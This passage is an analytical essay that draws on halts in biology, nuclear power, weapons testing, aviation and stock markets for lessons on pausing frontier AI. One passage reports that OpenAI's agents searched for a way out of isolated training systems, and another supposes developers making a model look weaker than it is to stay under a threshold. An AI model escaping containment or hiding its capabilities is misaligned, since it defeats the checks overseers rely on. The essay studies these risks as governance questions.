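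Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The scientists running those 10 projects lost time while officials decided whether to exempt them.

Interpreting the pause narrowly also caused problems. In 2016, NIH decided that bat coronavirus research by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021, NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to immediately report a worrying result from infected mice. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its 2018 progress report. NIH also said the viruses in question were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. Setting a numerical limit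 in advance did not prevent a dispute over compliance, because NIH relied on the researchers to report their own results.

The government had promised to lift the pause once it had a new policy, but set no firm deadline. Consultants wrote a risk and benefit study of about a thousand pages, an advisory board made recommendations in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals. Reviewers examined only a handful of projects under it in the following years. Supporters could take the low number as proof that the rule was well targeted, while critics could conclude that most dangerous work never reached the reviewers.

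### The restriction of 2025 and 2026

A broader set of rules was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace those rules within 120 days and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement came more than 14 months later, in July 2026.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) says the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

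The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) calls a shift from lists to a risk-based approach, explains how such projects could get caught. It covers research with any biological agent that could lead to one of seven outcomes and have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a change in which species the agent can infect, and resistance to useful drugs. Drug resistance is a standard subject of tuberculosis research. The scope has widened considerably since 2012:

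| Rule | Organisms | Result that concerned officials or scientists | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 voluntary pause | H5N1 | Easier spread between mammals | Researchers stop |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harm or easier airborne spread in mammals | No new funding |
| 2017 framework | Pathogens likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people | A more dangerous version | Special review |
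| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Any of seven outcomes, with serious consequences for society | No funding, or outside review in less certain cases |

The policy also separates dangerous research, which the government will not fund, from "potential" dangerous research, which it may fund after an outside review. Both categories are defined by the same seven outcomes. Research is dangerous if it seeks or achieves one of them or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, and potentially dangerous if it "could potentially" do so. The policy excludes results that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. For risks between highly unlikely and substantial, however, scientists have to make their own judgment and attest to it in writing. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous research, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

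A cautious scientist therefore has good reason to avoid research near the limits of the policy. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told Huxiu that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought it might be too loose or too strict in practice. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

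Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the broadly worded category, though it is less certain, because no list can cover every experiment scientists might devise. A list of three viruses would have missed a dangerous experiment on a fourth. The policy's outside review body could clarify the wording through precedents, but only after it has decided enough cases.

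The restart condition makes the delay worse. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end when agencies have issued their guidance and established the review body. Both conditions are administrative, so a safe project can stay on hold because an office is late. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, which puts the deadline in either November 2026 or January 2027. On November 24, a week after the earlier date, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still described the suspended research as paused pending NIH's requirements. By then the suspension had lasted more than 18 months. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the same weakness because its restart conditions are also administrative.

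### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each, and immune systems and enzymes often cannot recognise the other. A mirror bacterium would consist of the reversed forms. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that such an organism might evade immune defences and natural predators and spread out of control. They called on researchers not to create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

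Of the four warnings, the one about mirror life came furthest ahead of the technology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away, and that they published a 299-page technical report with their warning. Several of them had once wanted to create mirror organisms but changed their minds when they studied the evidence. Because they acted so early, few people had careers or investments that depended on creating mirror life.

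The danger from mirror bacteria is still a forecast. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report, notes that British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules could help a bacterium avoid the immune system but might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Nobody can test a complete mirror bacterium without first making one, so the evidence of safety that the scientists ask for may never exist, and their call could in practice amount to a permanent ban.

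Support for the warning has grown quickly. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who told *Nature* in 2025 that pretty much everyone agreed with that statement. A footnote in the July 2026 US policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. KZ24 reports that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy that month to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. It also reports that specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the subject. However, Huxiu found that no government had passed a law against the research, and that scientists were divided about a ban.

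Part of the difficulty is that scientists have agreed that nobody should make a mirror cell, but not on how close research may come to making one. They want mirror molecules for drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group did not object to them. But some of the tools for making large mirror molecules would also bring a mirror cell closer. The clearest example is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell. Letting researchers build every component separately could make the final step easy enough for one careless laboratory, but making them stop much earlier would mean losing useful medicines.

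Enforcement is also at an early stage. The Straits Times article recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would let governments check who is buying unusual components. Harvard Medical School notes that from July 2027, US researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Whether this would catch work on mirror life depends on what the suppliers look for. The lead time is valuable only if governments build such checks before the technology is ready.

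### What carries over to AI

These halts differ most in how precisely people defined the work they stopped and how they planned to restart it.

| Halt | Scope | Trigger | Decision-maker | Verification | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Clear: two types of experiment | A forecast of danger | Scientists | Informal, in a small field | Vague, but with a planned meeting to review it |
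| H5N1, 2012 | Clear: one virus and one property | Two finished experiments | Scientists | Informal | Fixed at 60 days, then replaced by national safety conditions |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Uncertain at the edges | Unrelated laboratory accidents | US government | Control of funding | A new policy, with no firm deadline |
| Gain of function, 2025 | Very broad | A presidential order | US government | Control of funding | Agency rules and a review body, both late |
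| Mirror life, 2024 | Clear goal, unclear earlier steps | A forecast of danger | Scientists, and governments for funding | Little so far | Compelling evidence of safety |

The success of the 1974 pause owed a lot to conditions that AI lacks. There were few leading laboratories, and the people who called for the pause included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique. Most of the money came from public funders. In 1975, Berg and colleagues wrote that the new methods still had no practical application. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts this with AI, arguing that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

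Commercial incentives soon began to influence biology too. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with other teams to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The breach was small, but it happened within about a year of the guidelines, when scientific prestige and a valuable drug were at stake.

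Public funding also gave officials a simple but limited means of enforcement. In its 2026 policy, the United States Government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work. Almost all frontier AI development is privately funded, so a government that wanted to pause it would need new legal powers or some other point of control, such as the supply of chips. The government also could not rely on publication to reveal violations, because an AI company can profit from a method it keeps secret.

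Biology's containment methods apply only partly to AI. When OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet, it did roughly what Berg and colleagues had recommended for riskier experiments. A rule that increases isolation as models become more capable would follow the same principle. But OpenAI's agents searched for a way out, which a weakened bacterium does not do. AI developers would therefore have to retest their barriers with each more capable model, and they could not relax the rules just because earlier models had caused no harm.

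The biological cases are good evidence that a pause works better with a clear scope and exit than with vague ones. In 1974 scientists could tell which experiments to defer, and they had a date for deciding what to do next. In 2012 the scope was equally clear, but the time limit was not tied to the decisions governments needed to make, so the pause overran. The two American funding pauses had less certain boundaries and depended on policies that officials had not yet written. Both lasted longer and stopped research that had little to do with the danger.

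The cases give much weaker support to the claim that planned halts are better than reactive ones. The bird flu pause and the 2025 suspension both began without a new laboratory accident, yet neither ended on time. Only the 2014 pause followed accidents, and its problems came at least as much from its wording as from its timing. None of the cases was a prepared emergency stop, so they cannot show how well one might work. They show how orderly each halt was, but not how much risk it removed, because nobody knows what would have happened if the deferred experiments had gone ahead.

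## Emergency stops in nuclear power, weapons testing, aviation and finance

Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges have prepared emergency stops, which the biological cases lack. Results have been mixed, both for these stops and for two other halts relevant to an AI pause, the suspension of nuclear weapons tests in 1958 and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

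On March 11, 2011, an earthquake set off a prepared emergency stop at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Control rods moved into the three running reactors automatically and ended the chain reaction. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction ends, and the tsunami that followed cut off power to the cooling pumps. All three reactors melted down. The operator had not prepared well enough to keep the fuel cool after the stop.

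Japan had no plan for shutting down its other reactors. Operators had to take each one offline for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 no reactor was running. That September, parliament set up a new regulator, which issued stricter safety standards in July 2013. Operators therefore had no lasting conditions for restarting until more than two years after the halt began. Two reactors ran for about a year in the meantime. The first reactor to meet the new standards restarted in August 2015. In *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* (2019), World Nuclear News, an industry outlet, counted nine restarts by October 2019.

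When Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the population. Earlier research had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, so they concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

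That comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the accident had already happened and no decision about the other reactors could have prevented the evacuation deaths. A fair test would compare the deaths from expensive electricity with the harm from any further accidents the shutdown prevented. That expected harm may have been small, but in 2011 nobody knew how many other plants had similar weaknesses. World fuel prices and a weaker yen also raised electricity prices, though comparing regions that relied on nuclear power to different degrees can remove some of this effect.

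Another study linked deaths to a different part of the response, the government's appeal to save energy. According to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, the study linked the appeal to 7,710 premature heat-related deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among older people. Some had used fans instead of air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues had found no significant effect of prices in hot weather. If their estimate for the cities held for the whole country, it would come to about 4,600 deaths over four years, compared with about 31,000 from the heat study. The two studies measure different effects, so both could be right, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either figure alone. A government that had planned for a shortage could also have taken the cheap precaution of telling older people to keep their air conditioning on.

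Around 2000, Gerhard Schröder's government negotiated a plan to phase out nuclear power in Germany gradually by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later extended the phase-out into the 2030s. Almost immediately after the Fukushima accident, Merkel suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline for testing. By the end of May 2011, her government had decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022, although nothing about the German reactors themselves had changed. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), the government made no cost-benefit assessment before it decided. The last reactors closed in April 2023, according to WePlanet, an advocacy group.

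Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, tried to supply one. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about power plants, electricity demand, fuel prices and weather from 2010 to 2017. The model predicted how much electricity each plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. On average, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. The working paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year:

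| Yearly cost | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Producing and importing replacement power | $1.6 billion | Higher operating costs |
| Damage to the climate | $1.8 billion | 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne |
| Deaths from local air pollution | $8.7 billion | About 1,100 deaths at $7.9 million each |

Most of the total depends on the estimate of deaths. When Jarvis and colleagues recalculated that estimate using pollution monitors near the plants, they got $4.3 billion, about half as much. They preferred the higher figure because its method covered more pollutants and better tracked how pollution spreads. The peer-reviewed version (Jarvis et al., 2022) gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

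One objection is that the closures made room for wind and solar power. Grist's *Why Germany had to phase out nuclear to build its renewables* (2011) discussed a reader's argument that keeping the reactors would have discouraged investment in alternatives. Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of this by assuming that Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017 without the closures. Even that generous assumption accounts for little more than half of the lost nuclear power. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), a summary of the published study, the finding that coal and imports filled most of the gap holds under a variety of assumptions.

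The benefit of the closures in preventing accidents is harder to measure. The Toulouse School of Economics uses an estimate of about $3 per megawatt-hour for the benefits, or less than $200 million a year. As a rough calculation, suppose a major accident costs €300 billion, an invented figure. The closures would then have to reduce the annual probability of an accident by one percentage point to justify even the lower cost of €3 billion a year. By 2011, two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had occurred in roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.13% chance of such an accident each year, less than a seventh of the reduction needed.

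Germany's nuclear exit is therefore good evidence that a halt made in alarm can cause more deaths than it prevents. It is weaker evidence against halts in general, because the calculation relies on decades of accident records and an upper limit on the damage one reactor can do, and AI has neither. Much of the harm came from the power sources that replaced the reactors. Germany could have closed coal plants first and the reactors later, and an AI halt that sent customers to a less careful developer would repeat the mistake. The phase-out plan from 2000 did not prevent this mistake. Officials had a timetable ready and used it, although they had learned almost nothing new about German reactors from the Fukushima accident.

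### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had announced the pause in advance and no accident had forced it, but they had not agreed how to verify it. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspections would lead to spying and reveal that it had greatly exaggerated how many weapons it could deliver.

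Without a treaty, each government only promised not to test. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes the moratorium as fragile from the start, with weapons establishments pressing to resume. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again, but promised to give notice. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The three original powers still held to the pause for almost three years, apart from two Soviet tests in the first days.

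The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium on September 1, 1961, a day or two after announcing the decision, and carried out dozens of tests in about two months. The largest, on October 30, had a yield of about 50 megatons. President Kennedy's government had been studying whether to resume testing but had prepared less. According to an official meeting record published in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the intelligence official Herbert Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring of 1961, with a heavy build-up in the north from July. He thought it had worked vigorously on new designs since 1958.

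The United States was readier to test underground than in the atmosphere. It exploded a device underground in Nevada on September 15, two weeks after the Soviet resumption, but did not begin an atmospheric series until April 1962. At the same meeting, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said it would be hard to test effectively and quickly enough underground, and that a test in outer space was two years away. The Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, therefore gained about seven months in atmospheric testing, then the most useful kind for large weapons.

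The lack of verification contributed to this failure indirectly, because the dispute over inspection prevented a treaty and, with it, any duty to give notice. The Soviet Union hid its preparations but not its tests, and other countries could detect large atmospheric explosions from far away. Even the inspections that the Americans wanted might have missed the preparations, since inspectors looking for underground explosions would not necessarily have visited the Arctic test site or the design laboratories. An AI agreement that monitored only large training runs would also leave preparations unmonitored.

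American officials drew a similar conclusion. In a letter of October 7, 1961, Seaborg opposed a return to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961* list of documents. Public anger about radioactive fallout kept up pressure for an agreement, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

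The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory, and required three months' notice of withdrawal. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have obeyed the atmospheric ban ever since, and the National Security Archive calls this a significant success for public health. But the archive points out that the treaty also helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. A ban that covers only the part of an activity outsiders can see may last for decades while the rest of the activity expands.

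### The Boeing 737 MAX

Between the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a written estimate of the danger but no rule that required it to act on it. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, a new flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

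The FAA responded quickly to the first crash. On November 7, 2018, it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover from such a dive, although the order did not mention MCAS by name. FlightGlobal reports that an FAA analysis completed on December 3 predicted as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if the system itself was not corrected. The FAA assumed that 1% of crews would fail to follow the new instructions. It assumed that the other 99% would react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

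The FAA let the aircraft fly for three main reasons. First, it used the analysis to decide how soon Boeing had to repair MCAS, and believed that the November order would keep passengers safe until then. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, was still defending that judgement a year later, as Aerospace America reported. Second, Boeing's own analysis agreed with the FAA's. Third, senior officials did not see a pattern in a single crash. In February 2019 the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told members of Congress that the crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

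The prediction of 15 crashes was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because it covered the whole life of the fleet, which Good Morning America puts at about 45 years. That averages one crash every three years. Since fewer than 400 of the expected 4,800 aircraft were flying in early 2019, the analysis implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in the next few months. The second crash came 97 days after the analysis. This could have been very bad luck, but the analysis much more likely underestimated the danger.

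Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS was the weak point. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing also had a financial stake in how much training pilots needed, because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the old model and the new one.

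A binding trigger might have forced the FAA to ground the aircraft in December, for example a rule that no fleet may fly with a known design fault that could cause more than one fatal crash over the fleet's lifetime. But whether such a trigger works depends on the estimate behind it. If analysts had assumed that one crew in 10,000 would fail, their prediction would have fallen to 0.15 crashes, and the aircraft could have kept flying under the same rule. Analysts usually depend on the manufacturer for data, as METR does when it assesses Anthropic.

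China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA followed on March 13, a day after completing a new risk analysis that supported the grounding. It cleared the aircraft to fly again on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors instead of relying on one. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had long resisted but had recommended in January 2020. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion.

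The restart went better than the stop because the FAA already had the legal power to ground aircraft, engineers who could examine the design, and an established process for certifying changes. It could refuse to let Boeing decide when the work was finished. No AI regulator has comparable powers, and when OpenAI resumed training in 2026, the company judged its own repairs.

### Closing stock markets

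The clearest comparison between improvised and prepared emergency stops comes from stock markets. On Monday, October 19, 1987, share prices fell around the world. Hong Kong's main index lost 11%, and New York's Dow Jones fell 22.6% later that day. Hong Kong's stock exchange then closed for the rest of the week because it wanted time to settle outstanding trades and because many local investors in index futures, which are bets on the future level of share prices, could not pay their losses.

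The government and banks used the closure to arrange a HK$2 billion rescue of the futures market, but investors could not sell their shares. When the exchange reopened on October 26, investors made four days of postponed sales at once and the index fell by 33%. This resembles a capability overhang, because the halt stopped trading without removing the pressure to sell.

Closing Hong Kong's stock market for four days in October 1987 probably changed when prices fell more than how far they fell. The market lost about 46% that month, while Australia's, which stayed open, lost about 42%. The closure also left investors unable to raise cash, which may have worsened their losses elsewhere.

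American exchanges stayed open during the 1987 crash, and a presidential commission recommended preparing automatic halts for the next one. The first market-wide circuit breakers came into force in October 1988. Exchanges originally set the thresholds in points on the Dow, so each threshold became a smaller percentage as share prices rose. The halts were first used in October 1997, when a fall that was no longer extraordinary stopped trading for half an hour and then closed the market for the day. Regulators later changed the thresholds to percentages, and lowered them after a sudden crash in 2010 did not trigger the circuit breakers.

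China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with thresholds that were lower and closer together:

| | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 15 minutes after a 7% fall | 15 minutes after a 5% rise or fall |
| Second halt | 15 minutes after a 13% fall | Rest of the day after a 7% rise or fall |
| Third halt | Rest of the day after a 20% fall | None |

The American rule stopped trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes after the main index, the S&P 500, fell by 7%, and the index did not reach the second threshold once trading resumed. On three of the four days the index closed lower than when the halt began, and on March 16 it ended 12% down. The halts gave investors time to check their positions and find buyers, and everyone knew when trading would restart. They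 did not stop the fall and were not meant to. A review found that the rule had worked as intended, but it was conducted by the exchanges, which operated the rule.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On the first, January 4, 2016, share prices fell by 5%, which halted trading for 15 minutes. Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%, which closed the market. On January 7, prices crossed both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, the second only a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker had done more harm than good because investors had hurried to sell as the threshold approached.

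### The magnet effect and AI thresholds

Economists call this hurry the magnet effect. An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell at all. Suppose that *p* is the probability of a halt before the investor would otherwise sell, *L* is the extra loss from having to wait, and *c* is the cost of selling immediately at a poor price. It makes sense to sell now if:

*p* × *L* > *c*

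If being caught in a halt would cost an investor 4% and selling now costs 1%, the investor should sell once the probability of a halt exceeds 25%. Each sale lowers the price and brings the threshold closer, which makes a halt more likely for everyone else. The rule can therefore cause the price fall that triggers it, even if such a fall would otherwise have been rare. The effect was especially strong in China because only two percentage points separated a short break from a full closure. Prices there had also moved by 5% in a day fairly often in 2015, which was enough to reach the first threshold.

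Market halts do not always have this effect. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell past the 7% threshold four times without then falling rapidly to the 13% threshold, perhaps because the second threshold was further away and a halt would last only 15 minutes. The size of *L* matters as much as the distance to the threshold.

An announced AI threshold could cause a similar rush if crossing it would stop every developer. A company that expected a long halt would want to finish its current model first, so that it could sell the model during the pause. In the formula, *L* would be the income and the lead it stood to lose, and *c* the cost of hurrying. Part of that cost would come from skipping safety tests, and if something went wrong, other people would bear much of the harm. The company would therefore undercount *c* and rush more readily than an investor, who bears the full cost of selling too early.

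The nuclear test moratorium is the best historical evidence that announcing a pause in advance can move activity earlier. In August 1958 Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing on October 31 if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada between September 12 and October 30, finishing hours before the deadline, and the Soviet Union held an intensive series of its own. Some of the reduction in testing during the pause was therefore only a change in timing.

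AI developers would find it harder than investors do to rush before a halt, because pretraining takes months and selling an investment can take seconds. But a law also takes months to pass, so companies would have time to start training runs early, buy more chips or release a model before its tests were complete. No government has yet adopted a halt that would bind all frontier developers, so there is no direct evidence of how they would behave.

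Whether companies would race towards a threshold depends on what crossing it stops. If it stops only the model that crosses it, a company has no reason to race towards it and a strong reason to stay just below it, or to make the model look weaker than it is. If one company's failed test stops similar models everywhere, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, rivals gain little by finishing first unless the rule exempts finished models. Companies would like such an exemption, but it would give them a reason to rush. Applying the limit equally to work already under way would remove most of that incentive, though companies would resist losing training runs they had paid for.

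Keeping the threshold secret would also prevent a rush, but then nobody could plan for it or check that the authorities applied it fairly. China's experience instead suggests avoiding a severe, sudden halt at a threshold that ordinary progress will soon reach. The threshold must still be low enough to catch a dangerous model.

### Choosing cases to fit a conclusion

| Case | Preparation | Trigger | Outcome |
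|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactors, 2011 | No plan for a national shutdown | Accident at one power station | Restart standards after more than two years, and deaths linked to costlier power and energy saving |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2011 | An earlier timetable for closure | Accident abroad | Permanent closure and more coal burning, at a cost of €3–8 billion a year |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | An agreed date, but no inspection or duty to give notice | The date | Almost three years without regular tests, then a sudden resumption |
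| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Legal powers and a certification process, but no binding trigger | Second crash | 20-month grounding and a redesigned system |
| Hong Kong stock exchange, 1987 | No rule for a closure of this length | Market crash | 33% fall on reopening |
| US circuit breakers, 2020 | Rules that regulators had revised over three decades | 7% fall | Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, though prices often fell further |
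| China's circuit breaker, 2016 | A new rule with thresholds close together | 5% and 7% falls | Withdrawn after four trading days |

Accurate facts about these halts can support either side, depending on which cases are chosen. Someone who favours planning could cite only Hong Kong and the American circuit breakers, and conclude that prepared halts work and improvised ones fail. An opponent could conclude the reverse by comparing China's circuit breaker with the grounding of the 737 MAX, which began under pressure but led to a thorough repair. Either side could also cite Germany's nuclear exit, because it was both a hasty reaction to a crisis and the revival of a plan.

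The famous cases are also unusual. Reactors often shut down automatically without making the news, and the FAA has not always waited for a second disaster. It grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery failures that killed nobody, and cleared it to fly about three months later with a redesigned battery. In January 2024 it grounded many 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight, again with no deaths. Someone who knew only about the 2019 grounding would think the FAA more reluctant to act than its wider record suggests.

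A fairer method would be to choose a type of halt first, such as airliner fleet groundings or market-wide trading halts, and then examine every case, including the uneventful ones. Researchers would also have to allow for the size of the crisis, because the American circuit breakers might look less successful if they had faced a fall like the one in 1987, and Hong Kong's closure might have seemed harmless in a milder week.

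Even a complete list of these crises would be biased, because people survived all of them to count the losses and change the rules. No method can remove this bias, so the record cannot show how often a society that waits for an accident has one it cannot recover from.

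## When preparation is worth its risks

The historical record cannot settle whether to prepare or wait, so the choice depends partly on estimates. Putting numbers on these estimates helps people see which ones matter most and where they disagree, though it does not make the estimates reliable. Economists have already worked out how to value keeping a choice open, which is part of the problem.

### The value of keeping a choice open

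Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974) studied irreversible projects. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who looks only at the expected benefit will build such roads too often, because that figure leaves out the chance to learn more before building.

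Suppose a planned road would bring a net benefit of 100 if the forest in its path is ordinary, or a net loss of 80 if the forest is precious. The figures are invented, and the two cases are equally likely. Building at once has an expected value of 10. If the planners first survey the forest for a year, they lose 10 to the delay but can avoid building if the forest is precious, so the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Delaying for a year without a survey would reduce the expected value of building from 10 to 0.

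Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what people learn by postponing an irreversible step. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. AI meets the first two, since nobody knows how dangerous future systems will be and a loss of control could be permanent.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built anything. That is true of a forest survey, but AI researchers learn a great deal by building and testing new systems, so an early pause would give up some of the knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also found that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

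The value of keeping options open supports preparing for a pause more clearly than it supports pausing. A government that registers AI chips and trains inspectors can still decide not to halt anything, and researchers keep learning in the meantime. But the ability to pause is valuable only if a government uses it well, and one that stopped AI development at every alarm might be better off without it. Some preparations are also hard to reverse, such as creating an agency with broad surveillance powers.

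### A comparison with replaceable numbers

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a catastrophe is coming unless a halt prevents it. Four probabilities then determine how much preparation helps:

- *s* is the chance that a survivable crisis comes first and serves as a warning.
- *w*₀ is the chance that an improvised halt works after such a crisis.
- *w*₁ is the chance that a prepared halt works.
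- *e* is the chance that preparation leads to a halt before any crisis.

A halt works if someone actually orders it and it prevents the catastrophe, including after development restarts. Without preparation, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is *s* × *w*₀. With preparation, a halt may come early, or it may come after a crisis. The gain from preparing is:

*e* × *w*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *s* × *w*₁ − *s* × *w*₀

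If *s* is 0.6, *w*₀ is 0.3, *w*₁ is 0.5 and *e* is 0.2, the gain is 0.10 + 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.16. Preparation would then raise the chance of avoiding the catastrophe from 18% to 34%.

The same formula can be rearranged to show where the gain comes from:

*s* × (*w*₁ − *w*₀) + *e* × (1 − *s*) × *w*₁

The first part of the gain, 0.12, comes from responding better to a crisis. The second, 0.04, comes from halting early in cases where no warning would have arrived in time. With these numbers, three quarters of the gain would remain even if nobody ever paused before a crisis. The table changes one input at a time.

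| Case | Changed input | Gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | None | 0.16 |
| Preparation never leads to an early halt | *e* = 0 | 0.12 |
| No survivable crisis comes first | *s* = 0 | 0.10 |
| Prepared halts work no better than improvised ones | *w*₁ = 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Prepared halts work worse | *w*₁ = 0.2 | −0.044 |

The quality of the preparation matters most. If a prepared halt is no more likely to work than an improvised one, the gain almost disappears. Below a *w*₁ of about 0.26, preparation does harm, which could happen if officials carried out a ready-made plan that did not fit the crisis. If there will be no warning shot, all of the gain comes from acting early.

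The model doesn't allow a second attempt if an early halt fails, although people might try again after a crisis. It also uses the same *w*₁ before and after a crisis, even though an early halt might have less public support and a late one would have to deal with more dangerous AI models. Readers who think the difference is large can use two values.

### The risk that preparation adds

The gain of 0.16 applies only if a catastrophe is coming. If the chance of that is 10%, preparation lowers the overall risk by 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Soares described expert estimates ranging from 2% to 90%, which give reductions of 0.32 to 14.4 percentage points.

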